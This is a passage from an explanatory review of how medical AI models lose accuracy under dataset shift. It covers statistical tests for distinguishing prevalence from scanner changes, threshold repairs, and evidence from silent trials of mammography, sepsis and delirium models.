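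The same numbers could arise if doctors merely recorded these diagnoses more carefully in patients with heart failure. That would be a difference in data acquisition, and only someone who knows how the hospital keeps its records could tell whether it had happened. These methods also rely on measures that average over individual patients, such as accuracy, so the calculation doesn't carry over directly to AUC, which compares pairs of patients.

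A small average drop in accuracy can hide a large drop for some patients. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that is 85% accurate at one hospital and 83% at another. If all the additional errors were in a tenth of the patients, accuracy in that group would have fallen by 20 points. The paper's method first tests whether any group above a chosen size has lost more than a chosen amount of accuracy, then looks for a few variables that could explain the loss. Testing only whether such a group exists takes less data than fully estimating the effect in every group. The method keeps a variable as a possible explanation unless the data rule it out, so with few patients the list may include variables that had nothing to do with the loss.

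## Statistical tests that identify which kind of change has occurred

Measuring how much each kind of change contributed to a fall in accuracy requires confirmed diagnoses, and a biopsy result can take weeks. Until then, a hospital has only the new images and the model's scores for them. It can compare these with a reference set, a labelled sample of the images on which the developers validated the model. Statistical tests can show that the two sets differ. With further assumptions, they can also suggest whether the share of sick patients has changed or the images look different.

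### Comparing the model's scores

The simplest check compares the model's scores in the two sets using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test calculates the share of images in each set that score above each possible value, then takes the largest gap between the two shares. The scores differ significantly if this gap is larger than chance would usually produce.

A change in prevalence affects these shares directly. Suppose 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones score above 0.5. If 10% of patients are sick, 17% of all patients score above 0.5. If 30% are sick, 31% do, which is a gap of 14 percentage points. At any score,

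gap = change in prevalence × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

which here is 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14. With 2,000 reference images and 500 new ones, a gap is significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36 × √(1/2,000 + 1/500) = 0.068, so the test should easily detect this change. Smaller changes are much harder to detect. If the prevalence in a screening programme rose from 2% to 4%, the same model would produce a gap of only 1.4 points, and the hospital would need at least 9,000 new images to notice it.

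A new scanner affects this comparison only if it changes the model's scores. A pneumonia model learns to respond to signs of pneumonia, so it may give similar scores to images from two scanners even if the images look quite different in other ways.

### Comparing features of the images

To find differences that the model's scores do not reflect, researchers compare the features, or lists of numbers, that an encoder produces from the images. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two sets of features are. It gives each pair of images a similarity, which is 1 if their features are identical and falls towards 0 as they differ more, and then calculates

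MMD² = average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the new set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If the average similarity between images is 0.60 within each set and 0.55 between the two sets, MMD² is 0.60 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.10. It would be close to zero for two sets from the same source. To check whether 0.10 could be due to chance, a computer repeatedly shuffles the images between the sets and recalculates MMD². The difference is significant if fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value of 0.10 or more.

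*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* compares the two approaches on several collections. The table shows how often each test detected a change in samples of 1,000 X-rays from PadChest, the Spanish collection.

| Change in the sample | Test on scores | Test on features |
|---|---|---|
| More pneumonia | 100% | 65% |
| Different share of women | 5% | 100% |
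| Different mix of two scanners | 75% | 100% |

The test on scores did not detect the change in the share of women, since it raised an alarm in about 5% of samples, as a test at the 5% level does when nothing has changed. The feature tests detected changes in prevalence less reliably, probably because X-rays with and without pneumonia are alike in most other respects. The test on scores often detected changes in scanners too, so an alarm from it does not prove that disease has become more common. The contrast was sharper on mammograms, where the test on scores detected 25% of acquisition shifts with 250 examinations and the feature tests detected at least 80%, as long as the encoder had some training.

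The choice of encoder also affects whether a change is detected. When the share of women in another X-ray collection fell from 44% to 25%, the pneumonia model's own features did not reveal the change, even in large samples. Encoders trained without labels were much better at detecting such changes, including one trained only on everyday photographs. The researchers attribute this to the pneumonia model keeping mainly information useful for recognising pneumonia, while an encoder with no particular task keeps a more general description of the image. In the paper's published reviews, one reviewer pointed out that such an encoder might still miss some characteristics.

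### From detecting a change to naming it

The same paper combines the two tests into a procedure meant to identify the type of change. Suppose the reference set has 2,000 X-rays, of which 80 (4%) show pneumonia, and 500 new X-rays arrive without diagnoses.

1. Detect: run both tests, with a stricter significance level because there are several comparisons. If neither finds a difference, stop.
2. Estimate the prevalence of pneumonia in the new images from the model's scores. Suppose the estimate is 20%.
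3. Resample the reference set to match, for example by keeping all 80 images with pneumonia and a random 320 of the others.
4. Test the features again. If the resampled reference set no longer differs significantly from the new images, conclude that only prevalence has changed.
5. If the features still differ, the images themselves have changed, and the scores decide whether prevalence has changed too. If the scores differed before the resampling but no longer do, conclude that both have changed. Otherwise, conclude that only the images have.

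The flag rate alone cannot distinguish more disease from more false alarms, but image features contain much more information. If only prevalence has changed, the new data contain the same kinds of healthy and sick images in different proportions, so the average features can move only along the line between the healthy and sick averages. A new scanner will usually move them in other directions as well, and resampling to change the proportions cannot remove that difference.

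The procedure can still give the wrong result. If a new scanner lowers the scores much as a fall in prevalence would, step 2 will estimate a lower prevalence and the resampled scores may match. The procedure would then indicate that both had changed, although only the scanner had. If both have changed and the scanner affects the scores, the scores may still differ after resampling, and the procedure would miss the change in prevalence. In a small sample, a real difference between scanners may also fail to reach significance at step 4, so the procedure would attribute the change to prevalence alone.

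### Estimating prevalence without diagnoses

Averaging the model's predicted risks is not enough to estimate the new prevalence. In the earlier example of a shadow on an X-ray, 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones had the shadow. A model developed where 40% of patients were sick would predict a risk of 84% for patients with the shadow and 13% for the others. At a hospital where 10% are sick, 17% of patients have the shadow, so the average predicted risk is 0.17 × 84% + 0.83 × 13% = 25%, compared with the true prevalence of 10%.

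Wen, Betken and Hang (2023), in *Class Probability Matching Using Kernel Methods for Label Shift Adaptation*, correct for this with two ratios. For sick patients, the ratio w₁ is the new prevalence divided by the reference prevalence, and w₀ is the corresponding ratio for healthy patients. The method looks for the values that satisfy

reference prevalence = average over new images of [risk / (w₁ × risk + w₀ × (1 − risk))]

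The denominator is how many times more common such an image is in the new data than in the reference data. Dividing by it weights each kind of image by how common it is in the reference data, so the average should equal the reference prevalence.

In the example, w₁ is 0.10/0.40 = 0.25 and w₀ is 0.90/0.60 = 1.5. The denominator is 1.34 for patients without the shadow and 0.45 for patients with it. The second value matches the ratio of their share of the new patients (17%) to their share of the reference patients (38%). The average is 0.17 × 0.84/0.45 + 0.83 × 0.13/1.34, which equals the required 40% when the figures are not rounded. Multiplying the reference prevalence by w₁ gives the new prevalence, 40% × 0.25 = 10%.

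The identification paper uses a later version of this method but inverts the ratio, defining it as reference prevalence over new prevalence. A later equation in the paper multiplies the ratio by the reference prevalence to get the new prevalence. With the printed definition, w₁ would be 4 and the new prevalence would be 160%. The equation works only if the ratio is new over reference, so the mistake appears to be in the printed definition. The conference version corrects the faulty definition of prevalence shift mentioned earlier but repeats the inverted ratio.

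The estimate is reliable only if P(X given Y) is unchanged, and a new scanner can change it. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives different imaging equipment as its example of such a change. The predicted risks must also be well calibrated on the reference data, and images of sick and healthy patients must differ enough to measure the proportion of each.

### How often the procedure was right

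With 500 new images, the procedure correctly identified 85% of prevalence shifts and 89% of acquisition shifts on average. With 1,000 images, it identified 95% of prevalence shifts and 85% of mixed shifts. For mixed shifts in acquisition and prevalence, it was right for 100% of eye image samples, 79% of mammogram samples and 77% of PadChest samples. The conference version, which covers a different selection of scenarios, reports 91% for prevalence shifts and 87% for changes in the images with 500 images, but only 75% when prevalence and the share of women both changed.

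The researchers created all these shifts by resampling existing collections. In PadChest, for example, they raised the share of patients with pneumonia from 4% to 20% or 30%, or changed one of its two scanners' share of the X-rays from 42% to 25% or 75%. Changing prevalence this way did not alter how sick or healthy patients' images looked, so the main assumption of the prevalence estimate was bound to hold. In a real outbreak, the new patients might also be sicker, or staff might use portable machines more often. The changes in prevalence were also large, and the procedure might do worse at a hospital where disease becomes only slightly more common while other things change too.

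For the eye images, the researchers simulated acquisition shifts by mixing collections from the United States, France and India in different proportions. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) lists these collections as differing in scanner, prevalence and population. The procedure's perfect score on eye images therefore shows that it could tell the collections apart, but not that it recognised a difference in equipment.

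The procedure does not distinguish acquisition shift from population shift. It counts both a fall in the share of women and a change of scanner as changes in the images. The researchers suggest also tracking recorded details such as age and sex, although these cannot reveal a change in prevalence and may not include whatever has changed. No test on unlabelled data can detect a pure annotation shift, because a new rule for assigning diagnoses leaves the images and the scores unchanged.

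### When the wrong repair does harm

If only prevalence has changed, the ratios from the prevalence estimate can also correct the predicted risks. In the shadow example, they lower the risk from 84% to 47% for patients with the shadow and from 13% to 2% for the others, which are the correct risks at a hospital where 10% of patients are sick.

Now suppose that 40% of patients are still sick, but a new scanner shows the shadow less clearly, so it is visible in 35% of sick patients and 5% of healthy ones. The shadow is again visible in 17% of all patients. The model's scores have the same distribution as before, so the estimated prevalence is still 10% and the correction is the same.

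| | Patients with the shadow | Patients without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model's original prediction | 84% | 13% |
| After correcting for prevalence | 47% | 2% |
| True risk if prevalence fell to 10% | 47% | 2% |
| True risk if the scanner changed | 82% | 31% |

With the new scanner, the original prediction for patients with the shadow is almost right, and the correction makes it much worse. For patients without the shadow, the original prediction is already too low, and the correction lowers it further.

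The opposite mistake is to treat a change in prevalence as a change of scanner. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, correct for scanner changes by forcing the scores from a new scanner to have the same distribution as those from the reference scanner. If 5% of patients score above 0.60 on the reference scanner and 5% score above 0.30 on the new one, a score of 0.30 on the new scanner becomes 0.60. This would fully correct the scores in the earlier example, in which a second scanner halved every score.

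They tested it on a breast cancer model whose threshold they had set using mammograms from Hologic machines. On IMS Giotto machines, the repair raised the sum of sensitivity and specificity, minus 1, from 0.295 to 0.651. This measure barely changed on Siemens machines (from 0.599 to 0.594) and GE machines (from 0.644 to 0.640), but the repair largely restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity. About 250 examinations from the new machine were enough for the repair. In a simulated software update that sharpened the images, the method adapted quickly using only the previous two weeks of examinations.

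Aligning the scores does not change how the model ranks patients on each machine, so it cannot correct a less accurate ranking. It also requires prevalence to stay roughly the same. In the earlier example of rising alerts, a model with 90% sensitivity flagged 67 of every 1,000 patients when 20 per 1,000 were sick. If 100 per 1,000 became sick, the same threshold would still catch about 90 of them. But aligning the scores would bring the number flagged back to 67, so the model would miss at least 33 sick patients instead of about 10.

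This problem can arise even when a hospital's overall prevalence is stable, because the method aligns each scanner separately. If the sickest patients are imaged on a portable machine, as at Mount Sinai, the method will adjust their higher scores as if the equipment had caused them. When the correct prevalence is known, Roschewitz and colleagues recommend first resampling the reference set to match it. They advise against using the method automatically when the cause of a change is unclear, and suggest waiting a few days so that staff can look for other explanations.

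Identifying the type of change should therefore help a hospital choose the right repair. But another reviewer of the identification paper noted that the researchers did not test this by applying repairs based on the type of change identified. Changing the predicted risks may also not be enough. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) says that a change in prevalence matters for the rule that turns scores into decisions and for how hospitals measure performance.

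### Changes that do not affect performance

A statistical test can detect a change that makes no difference to the model's accuracy. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as making them brighter, blurrier or noisier, and gave them to two existing disease models. A test on the models' internal features raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and a test on their outputs did so in 52%.

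The researchers then changed the features in a way that could not affect the outputs. The last layer of each model calculates its outputs as weighted sums of 1,024 features, and many combinations of changes to those features cancel out in every sum. They added such changes at three strengths in each model. The feature test raised an alarm all six times, and the output test never did. Each model's accuracy was unchanged, so taking a model out of use because of the feature alarm would have been unnecessary.

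Feature tests can also miss changes that matter. In two more networks, the researchers shifted the features just enough to move the outputs by a set amount. At the two larger shifts, the predicted risks became less accurate and the output test always raised an alarm, but the feature test never did.

Badea and colleagues also asked which measurements best predicted the harm. The change in the average predicted risk was the best predictor of errors in the predicted risks. The MMD on features best predicted a fall in AUC, while the change in average predicted risk did worse than assuming the average fall seen in other alterations. These rankings may not hold elsewhere, because the alterations were artificial and both original models had AUCs below the researchers' preset minimum of 0.75.

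### When one patient's scan is unusual

Tests on groups of images cannot tell a doctor whether a particular patient is ill. Normative models address this by comparing one person's measurements with those of healthy people. *Site effects how-to and when* likens them to the growth charts that doctors use for children. For a measurement such as the thickness of a brain region, the model calculates

z = (measured value − value expected for age, sex and site) / normal spread

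Suppose a patient's measurement is 2.30 mm, and healthy people of the same age and sex average 2.50 mm with a standard deviation of 0.10 mm. The patient's z-score is −2, lower than about 98% of healthy people. But if this scanner reads 0.15 mm too low, the expected value is 2.35 mm and the z-score is only −0.5. Without the site term in the model, the scanner's error would look like thinning of the brain.

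To estimate the site term, a hospital needs scans of healthy people from its own scanner. Using patients instead could remove signs of their illness, as with ComBat. With 25 healthy people, the estimate has an uncertainty of 0.10/√25 = 0.02 mm, or 0.2 on the z-scale. With four, the uncertainty is 0.5 on the z-scale, enough to make an ordinary patient look somewhat abnormal. *Regional, circuit and network heterogeneity of brain abnormalities in psychiatric disorders* describes a way to link the estimates for different sites, so that a site with few scans can use information from the others.

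Researchers have adapted large models to new scanners in this way. *Personalizing progressive changes to brain structure in Alzheimer's disease using normative modeling* starts from a model trained on 58,836 scans from 82 sites. The researchers adjusted it with 70% of the healthy volunteers at each site of an Alzheimer's study, then calculated z-scores for the other 30% and for the patients. The healthy volunteers left out of the adjustment are an important check on it, because their z-scores should centre on zero at every site. If they don't, the model has not fully accounted for the scanner. *A 10-Year Longitudinal Study of Brain Cortical Thickness* adapted a model from 77 sites to three scanners in Oslo.

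Repeated scans of the same children offer a stronger check. The Generation R study scanned children's brains in three rounds and changed scanners after the first, so a difference between rounds could come from growth or from the scanner. *Estimating cortical thickness trajectories in children across different scanners using transfer learning* sets aside 1,317 scans from children who took part in all three rounds. Their raw measurements should change, but their z-scores should stay similar because the model accounts for age and scanner. The paper also sets aside 211 first-round scans of children aged 8.6 to 10.7, an age range that both scanners covered. After the adjustment, z-scores in this age range should have a similar distribution on either scanner.

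### Detectors that react to both illness and equipment

Anomaly detectors look for unusual areas in a scan without being trained on particular diseases. Many learn to redraw healthy brains, then mark where a patient's scan differs from the redrawn version. *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* (2025) tests such methods on stroke patients scanned on familiar and unfamiliar machines. The researchers matched the two groups on the amount of damaged tissue, so that stroke size could not explain a difference in the detectors' performance.

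The size of the damaged area affected accuracy more than the scanner did. All the methods did worse on smaller areas, where the gap between familiar and unfamiliar scanners was also smaller. That smaller gap doesn't show that an unfamiliar scanner is harmless for patients with small strokes, because a method that finds little of the damage on any scanner has little accuracy to lose. For larger areas, even the best methods were markedly less accurate on unfamiliar scanners.

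Out-of-distribution detectors give each whole scan a single score for how much it differs from the training data. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) tests a range of them on brain MRI. The table shows the AUC of four detectors for distinguishing familiar scans from three other groups.

| Detector | Different scanner | Stroke | Brain tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | 0.976 | 0.982 | 0.970 |
| KNN | 0.976 | 0.963 | 0.967 |
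| SHE | 0.865 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| ReAct | 0.575 | 0.542 | 0.679 |

The KNN detector measures how far a scan's features are from those of the most similar training scans. It reacted about as strongly to a different scanner as to a stroke or a tumour, so a doctor cannot tell from a high score which of these is present. ReAct, a weaker detector, did little better than guessing for either a new scanner or a stroke. The stroke and tumour scans also came from separate collections with their own equipment, so detectors that seemed to detect illness may partly have been detecting the scanner.

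A scan can also look unusual because something went wrong on a familiar machine. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) includes very noisy images and missing data among the anomalies that can make a model fail suddenly on a single patient. A doctor might first check for such faults and repeat the scan if necessary.

Other patients' scans from the same machine can help to separate the remaining explanations. Suppose a detector usually gives training scans a score of about 10 and gives a new patient's scan 40. If the last 50 patients on that machine averaged 38, a score of 40 is ordinary for that machine and is little evidence about this patient. If they averaged 12, something about this patient or this scan is unusual. The comparison is less useful if the machine scans only very ill people, and impossible for the first patient on a new machine. Scanning some healthy volunteers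 before the machine enters service would provide a baseline for both cases.

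## Observations of models in clinical use and in silent trials

The most direct way to learn how a model behaves with today's patients and machines is to run it on their data. In a silent trial, the software scores patients as they arrive, but clinicians don't see the scores, so the model cannot influence care. Everything that has changed since the developers collected their data affects the results, but the hospital sees only the combined effect.

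### Google's mammography system at 12 British sites

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, published in March 2026, combines a test on old images with a silent trial. The researchers first ran Google's system on stored mammograms, mostly from 2015 and 2016, of 115,973 women from five British screening services. Two people read each mammogram in British screening, and the study compared the AI with the first reader. The AI flagged 6.5% of women and the first reader 5.5%. Of the cancers found at that screening or in the next 39 months, the AI had flagged 54.1% and the first reader 43.7%.

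Between November 2023 and February 2024, the system ran silently at 12 sites belonging to two of the five services. The researchers had set each service's threshold using mammograms from around 2016. After about two weeks, they compared the AI with the first readers and raised the thresholds, because they wanted the percentage of women the AI flagged to be at most two points higher than the percentage the first readers flagged.

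| | First reader, before | AI, before | First reader, after | AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 3.8% | 11.3% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Service 2 | 5.3% | 12.3% | 4.7% | 10.0% |

The new threshold brought service 1 to the two-point limit, but service 2 was still 5.3 points above its readers. The AUC, calculated per breast, was 0.98 in both the trial and the older data, even though the AI at first flagged more than twice as many women as the readers did.

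An increase in cancer cannot explain the high flag rates. Prevalence alone could raise the share flagged from 6.5% to 11.3% only if about five more women in every hundred had cancer. Screening found cancer in 0.79% of the women in the trial, and even long follow-up of the older group found it in only 1.7%. The AI was therefore giving higher scores to healthy women. Because the AUC was unchanged, the model had probably not lost its ability to rank patients.

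However, that AUC may somewhat overstate the AI's accuracy. Follow-up in the trial lasted three months, so nearly all the cancers it counted were ones that the human readers had caught. If the AI flagged a woman whom the readers had cleared, nobody examined her further, so a real tumour would have counted as a false alarm. Cancers that both the AI and the readers missed would not have been counted.

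In the older data, the AI flagged 10.9% of women imaged on the Hologic Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% of those imaged on an earlier Hologic model, the Lorad Selenia, so a complete switch to the newer machine could have produced most of the rise. But the two machines imaged different women, and each service had its own threshold, so part of the gap may be due to which services owned the newer machines. Comparing the machines within one service over the same months would remove some of this uncertainty, and rescanning the same women on both machines would remove more.

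The researchers also mention a different mix of cases and say that readers had become more selective, especially at service 2. This change would widen the gap between reader and AI but could not raise the AI's flag rate. The trial data can't show how much of the rise came from new machines and how much from a different group of women, because the images used to set the thresholds were eight years older than those in the trial. Such gaps are probably common, since Mackenzie and colleagues warn hospitals that an AI product's training images are likely to be older than the hospitals' current equipment.

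The figures before and after the reset also come from different weeks. First readers at service 1 flagged more women in the second period, although their procedure had not changed, and a larger share of the women in that period had cancer. Applying both thresholds to the same women measures the effect of the reset more fairly, and the researchers did this for the later weeks.

The trial also tested whether the software could run in a working service. The median wait after screening was 18 minutes for the AI's result and two days for the first human reading. The analysis left out 1,612 of the 10,878 examinations (15%), for reasons such as breast implants, extra views or invalid image files. A service that replaced its second reader with the AI would still need people to read such examinations.

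### Three machines and a software upgrade

The Swiss comparison of mammography machines avoids the eight-year gap because all its images come from one screening programme in 2022 and 2023. Blum and colleagues ran the AI on stored images, so their results show what the programme would have got if it had used the software. The table gives the results with a single threshold of 23 and with a separate threshold for each machine.

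| Machine | Flagged, single threshold | Sensitivity, single threshold | Separate threshold | Flagged, separate threshold | Sensitivity, separate threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 90.5% | 37 | 12.9% | 87.8% |
| GE | 22.7% | 90.5% | 30 | 17.2% | 90.5% |
| Philips | 5.0% | 65.7% | 16 | 8.4% | 77.1% |

Replacing the single threshold with separate ones reduced the share of all women flagged from 18.6% to 12.7%, mainly by removing false alarms on the Siemens and GE machines. The number of cancers the AI missed fell less, from 16 to 14 of the 115 that radiologists had found at screening. It fell from 12 to 8 of 33 on Philips machines but rose from 2 to 4 of 62 on Siemens machines.

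Even these results are a best case, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same mammograms they used to measure performance. There were too few cancers to set some aside for a separate test. The GE sensitivity is based on only 21 cancers and could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 99%.

Even with a separate threshold, the scores could mislead radiologists who see them. Among cancers found at screening, the median score was 75 on Siemens machines and 28 on Philips machines. A radiologist who reads images from both and has learned that tumours usually score around 75 might dismiss a real tumour with a score of 28. The manufacturer had licensed the AI for all three machines, and the programme learned of the difference only from the study.

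A software upgrade can cause the same problem in a programme that keeps its machines. de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, tested a commercial AI on three years of images from a regional British programme. The share of women the AI would have recalled roughly tripled after an upgrade to the mammography software. The timing suggests acquisition shift, and cancer is so rare in screening that a rise in prevalence could hardly explain the increase. Adjusting the threshold lowered the recall rate from 47.7% to 13.0%. With a threshold for each software version, the AI would have recalled 277 of the 303 cancers found at screening and 47 of the 138 that appeared between screenings.

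The AI can also change. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of one mammography product. The older version gave a high risk score to 642 of 737 cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 689. If a hospital updated the AI and the mammography software in the same month, it could not tell from the flag rate which update had caused a change.

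Running both versions of the AI on the same images would isolate the effect of the AI update. *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography* describes such a comparison, using test sets from a quality-assurance scheme for British breast screening. These sets contain a much higher share of cancers than ordinary screening does, so they cannot be used to estimate how many women a new version would flag in practice. Testing on a fixed set of old images also cannot detect a change in the mammography machines.

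### Sepsis alerts before and during the pandemic

Models that use hospital records can also perform worse than expected in clinical use, and the cause is often harder to find because there is no machine to compare. The best-known example is a sepsis model that hundreds of American hospitals have used, made by Epic, a supplier of electronic record systems. The University of Michigan tested it on almost 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, according to DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that the AUC was 0.63 and that the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis while raising alerts in 18% of stays. The model therefore caught about a third of cases, less than twice the 18% expected if the same number of alerts had been assigned to stays at random.

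*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports similar problems in two county emergency departments. The model's sensitivity for sepsis within six hours of an alert was 14.7%, and 7.6% of alerts were correct. The model raised an alert in 2,253 visits by patients with sepsis, but in half of these visits the alert came after the sepsis had begun. These results apply to version 1 of the model, and later versions need to be tested separately.

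Poor results at a new hospital don't establish that the change of hospital caused them. The researchers in the county study describe their results as only slightly worse than those in Epic's own published analysis. If that is right, much of the weakness may have existed before the model was moved. To measure how much the move worsened performance, they would need results from the original hospitals with the same definition of sepsis and the same time window.

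A change over time is easier to see in data from the pandemic. Wong and colleagues, whose study of 24 hospitals appears earlier, followed the same Epic model and published patient counts as well as percentages. On a given day three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, 953 of 10,159 patients set off an alert, compared with 1,363 of 6,634 three weeks after it.

These counts can separate two causes of the rise from 9% to 21%. If none of the patients who no longer came would have set off an alert, the remaining 6,634 would still have produced 953 alerts, or 14%. The fall in patient numbers can therefore explain at most five of the 11 percentage points. The other six come from 410 additional alerts a day, which losing low-risk patients could not have created.

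A local change in record-keeping is an unlikely cause of the additional alerts. The hospitals belonged to four health systems in different parts of the country, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, and the researchers aligned the data by the date of each system's first case. The patients had changed, and some alerts were probably correct because severe COVID-19 can itself lead to sepsis, a form of the disease that did not exist when the developers trained the model. Other patients may have had a fever and fast breathing without sepsis. Without diagnoses, nobody can tell how many of the 410 alerts were correct.

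### A simulated deployment in Toronto

Researchers can also run a model on old records in chronological order, as if it had been in use at the time. Unlike in a live trial, they already know the outcomes. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) did this with 143,049 patients from the general medical wards of seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. Their model predicted each day whether a patient would die in hospital within the next two weeks. A separate monitor checked for data shifts by comparing the model's outputs for different groups of patients, without using the outcomes.

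In February 2015, two hospitals replaced their troponin test, which detects heart damage, with a more sensitive version. Although this changed how the data were acquired, the monitor did not detect a shift. It did detect one when another hospital changed the number of BNP tests (for heart failure) and D-dimer tests (for blood clots) it performed. A change in how often doctors order a test can evidently affect a model more than a change in the test itself.

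The changes in test numbers also coincided with worse predictions for some patients. The AUC fell by 0.12 for those with respiratory disease and, after the change in BNP testing, by 0.26 for those with diseases of the nervous system. The published margins of error come from training the model five times, so they do not account for how few patients some of these groups may contain. The cause of the changes in testing is also uncertain. Doctors may have ordered fewer D-dimer tests because they had adopted a stricter rule for ordering them, which is an acquisition shift, or because fewer patients arrived with suspected clots.

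Models trained at academic hospitals also worked at community hospitals, but models trained at community hospitals did worse at academic ones. Subasri and colleagues suggest that this may be because community hospitals admitted more patients from nursing homes, and because of differences between city and suburb. Both would be population shifts. Training on data from all seven hospitals raised the AUC by an average of 0.04 at both types of hospital. However, as the researchers fine-tuned a model on more data from community hospitals, its performance at academic hospitals steadily fell.

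The monitor found no shift when the researchers compared all patients from the COVID-19 pandemic with earlier ones. When they used a moving 14-day window, it found one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. A comparison over many months can dilute a short disturbance so much that the monitor misses it, but small changes are harder to detect in short windows because they contain fewer patients.

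Subasri and colleagues then updated the model whenever the monitor detected a shift. This worked better than updating at fixed intervals, and the best version used the previous 60 days of data. Training for too long made the model lose what it had learned from earlier patients. They report that updating raised the AUC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with not updating. The unchanged model would then have had an AUC of at most 0.56, which is hard to reconcile with the values of 0.75 to 0.87 they give for various groups of diagnoses. Updating may well have helped, but the size of the benefit needs confirmation.

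### A delirium model that moved to a second hospital

Some models keep working after they move into clinical use. *Machine Learning Multimodal Model for Delirium Risk Stratification* (Friedman, Parchure and colleagues, 2025) describes a model developed at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York to predict delirium, a sudden state of confusion common in older patients. The model uses measurements from the patient's record and words from nurses' and doctors' notes. Since February 2023 it has scored patients aged 60 and over outside intensive care every day, and a specialist team uses the scores to decide whom to examine first. Its AUC was 0.82 on test patients from earlier years and 0.94 in live use.

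The hospital group then ran the model at Mount Sinai Morningside without retraining it. Yesil (2026), in *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing*, reports an AUC of 0.91 there, although the patients were older and differed in ethnicity, dementia rates and the share who had come for surgery. The monthly detection rate for delirium rose from 9.2% to 19.6%. About three-quarters of flagged patients did not have delirium, and the study did not show shorter stays or fewer complications.

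Both hospitals belong to the same health system, so they probably record patients' data in similar ways. Performance can drop more when a model moves to an unrelated institution. *Artificial Intelligence in Delirium Care* describes a model for older intensive-care patients; its AUC fell from about 0.85 to between 0.74 and 0.78 on an outside dataset.

The live AUC of 0.94 is probably also too high, because the model helped to decide which patients received a diagnosis. In 13 months at the first hospital, the model scored 19,615 admissions, while the team examined patients in 3,031 admissions and found delirium in 519. The published sensitivity, specificity and share of correct flags imply about 540 cases among all the scored admissions, so unexamined patients seem to have been counted as free of delirium.

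Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and delirium is present in 20 of the flagged patients and 18 of the others. The team examines everyone flagged but only 50 of the other 900, and finds 20 cases in the first group and one in the second. The recorded sensitivity is 20 out of 21, or 95%, but the true sensitivity is 20 out of 38, or 53%, because 17 cases were among the patients the team didn't examine.

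The same selection raises the detection rate, which is the share of examinations that find delirium. At the first hospital it rose from 4.4% to 17.2%, but it would have risen even if the team had found no more cases, because the team now spent less time on low-risk patients. The number of cases is better evidence of a benefit, since the team found delirium in 184 of 3,992 admissions before the model and in 519 of 3,031 afterwards. This comparison still has weaknesses, because the two periods were five years apart and the team had begun to examine some patients more than once.

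### Late diagnoses and small numbers

Hospitals that monitor a model in use usually lack the information they most need, which is whether each patient has the disease. In the British trial, the researchers reset the thresholds after two weeks, but cancers that screening had missed could take three years to appear, so they had to rely on the share of women flagged. A change in that share can quickly reveal a large problem, but not whether the model is missing more cancers.

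The share of women flagged also varies by chance. Suppose a service screens 400 women a week and its AI flags 6.7% of them on average. That is about 27 women in a typical week, but the number can be as low as 17 or as high as 37, or 4% to 9% of the women screened. If the true rate doubled, the service would probably notice within a week. If it rose from 6.7% to 8%, the service would need several months of data to be reasonably sure of noticing.

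Sensitivity takes far longer to measure because the precision of the estimate depends on the number of cancers. In an eight-month silent run of another mammography AI in South Birmingham, human readers recalled 416 women, of whom 78 had breast cancer (*Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*, 2024). If a model caught 90% of 78 cancers, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 83% to 97%, so 78 cancers would be too few to reliably detect a fall from 90% to 85%.

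Checking separate groups of patients takes longer still. The researchers in the British trial estimate that each group needs 150 to 200 cancers, or about 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, to measure sensitivity to within five percentage points. A service that screens 400 women a week would reach 10,000 examinations in about six months, but would need almost five years for a group that makes up a tenth of its patients. Its machines and software would probably change in that time. Combining data from several services would be faster, but would mix results from different equipment.

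Participants interviewed for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* commonly reported that models worked on one group of patients and then failed on others. The paper lists new laboratory hardware and new treatment guidelines among the changes that can make predictions fail. The people who know about a new analyser or guideline may not be the people who monitor the model's output.

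### When a model changes the outcome it predicts

Once clinicians can see a model's output, a fall in its measured accuracy may mean that it is helping. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study of software that automatically called a hospital's emergency team to patients at risk. After the hospital introduced it, the team received more calls and fewer patients died. Such alerts are meant to save lives, but the study does not prove that these did, because other things may have changed too.

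Suppose that a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients and predicts a 20% risk of death for each of them. Without extra care, 20 of the flagged patients and 18 of the others would die, which gives the yes-or-no flag an AUC of 0.72. If an emergency team visits every flagged patient and prevents half of their deaths, the AUC drops to 0.63 and the model appears to overestimate the flagged patients' risk by a factor of two, even though neither the patients nor the data acquisition has changed.

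Retraining could then do harm. A model trained on the new records would learn that such patients have a 10% risk of dying. If the hospital calls the team only for risks above 15%, the team would stop visiting these patients, and deaths would return to 20. This feedback loop is the reverse of the self-fulfilling prophecies described earlier. Subasri and colleagues list such loops among the risks of updating a model continually.

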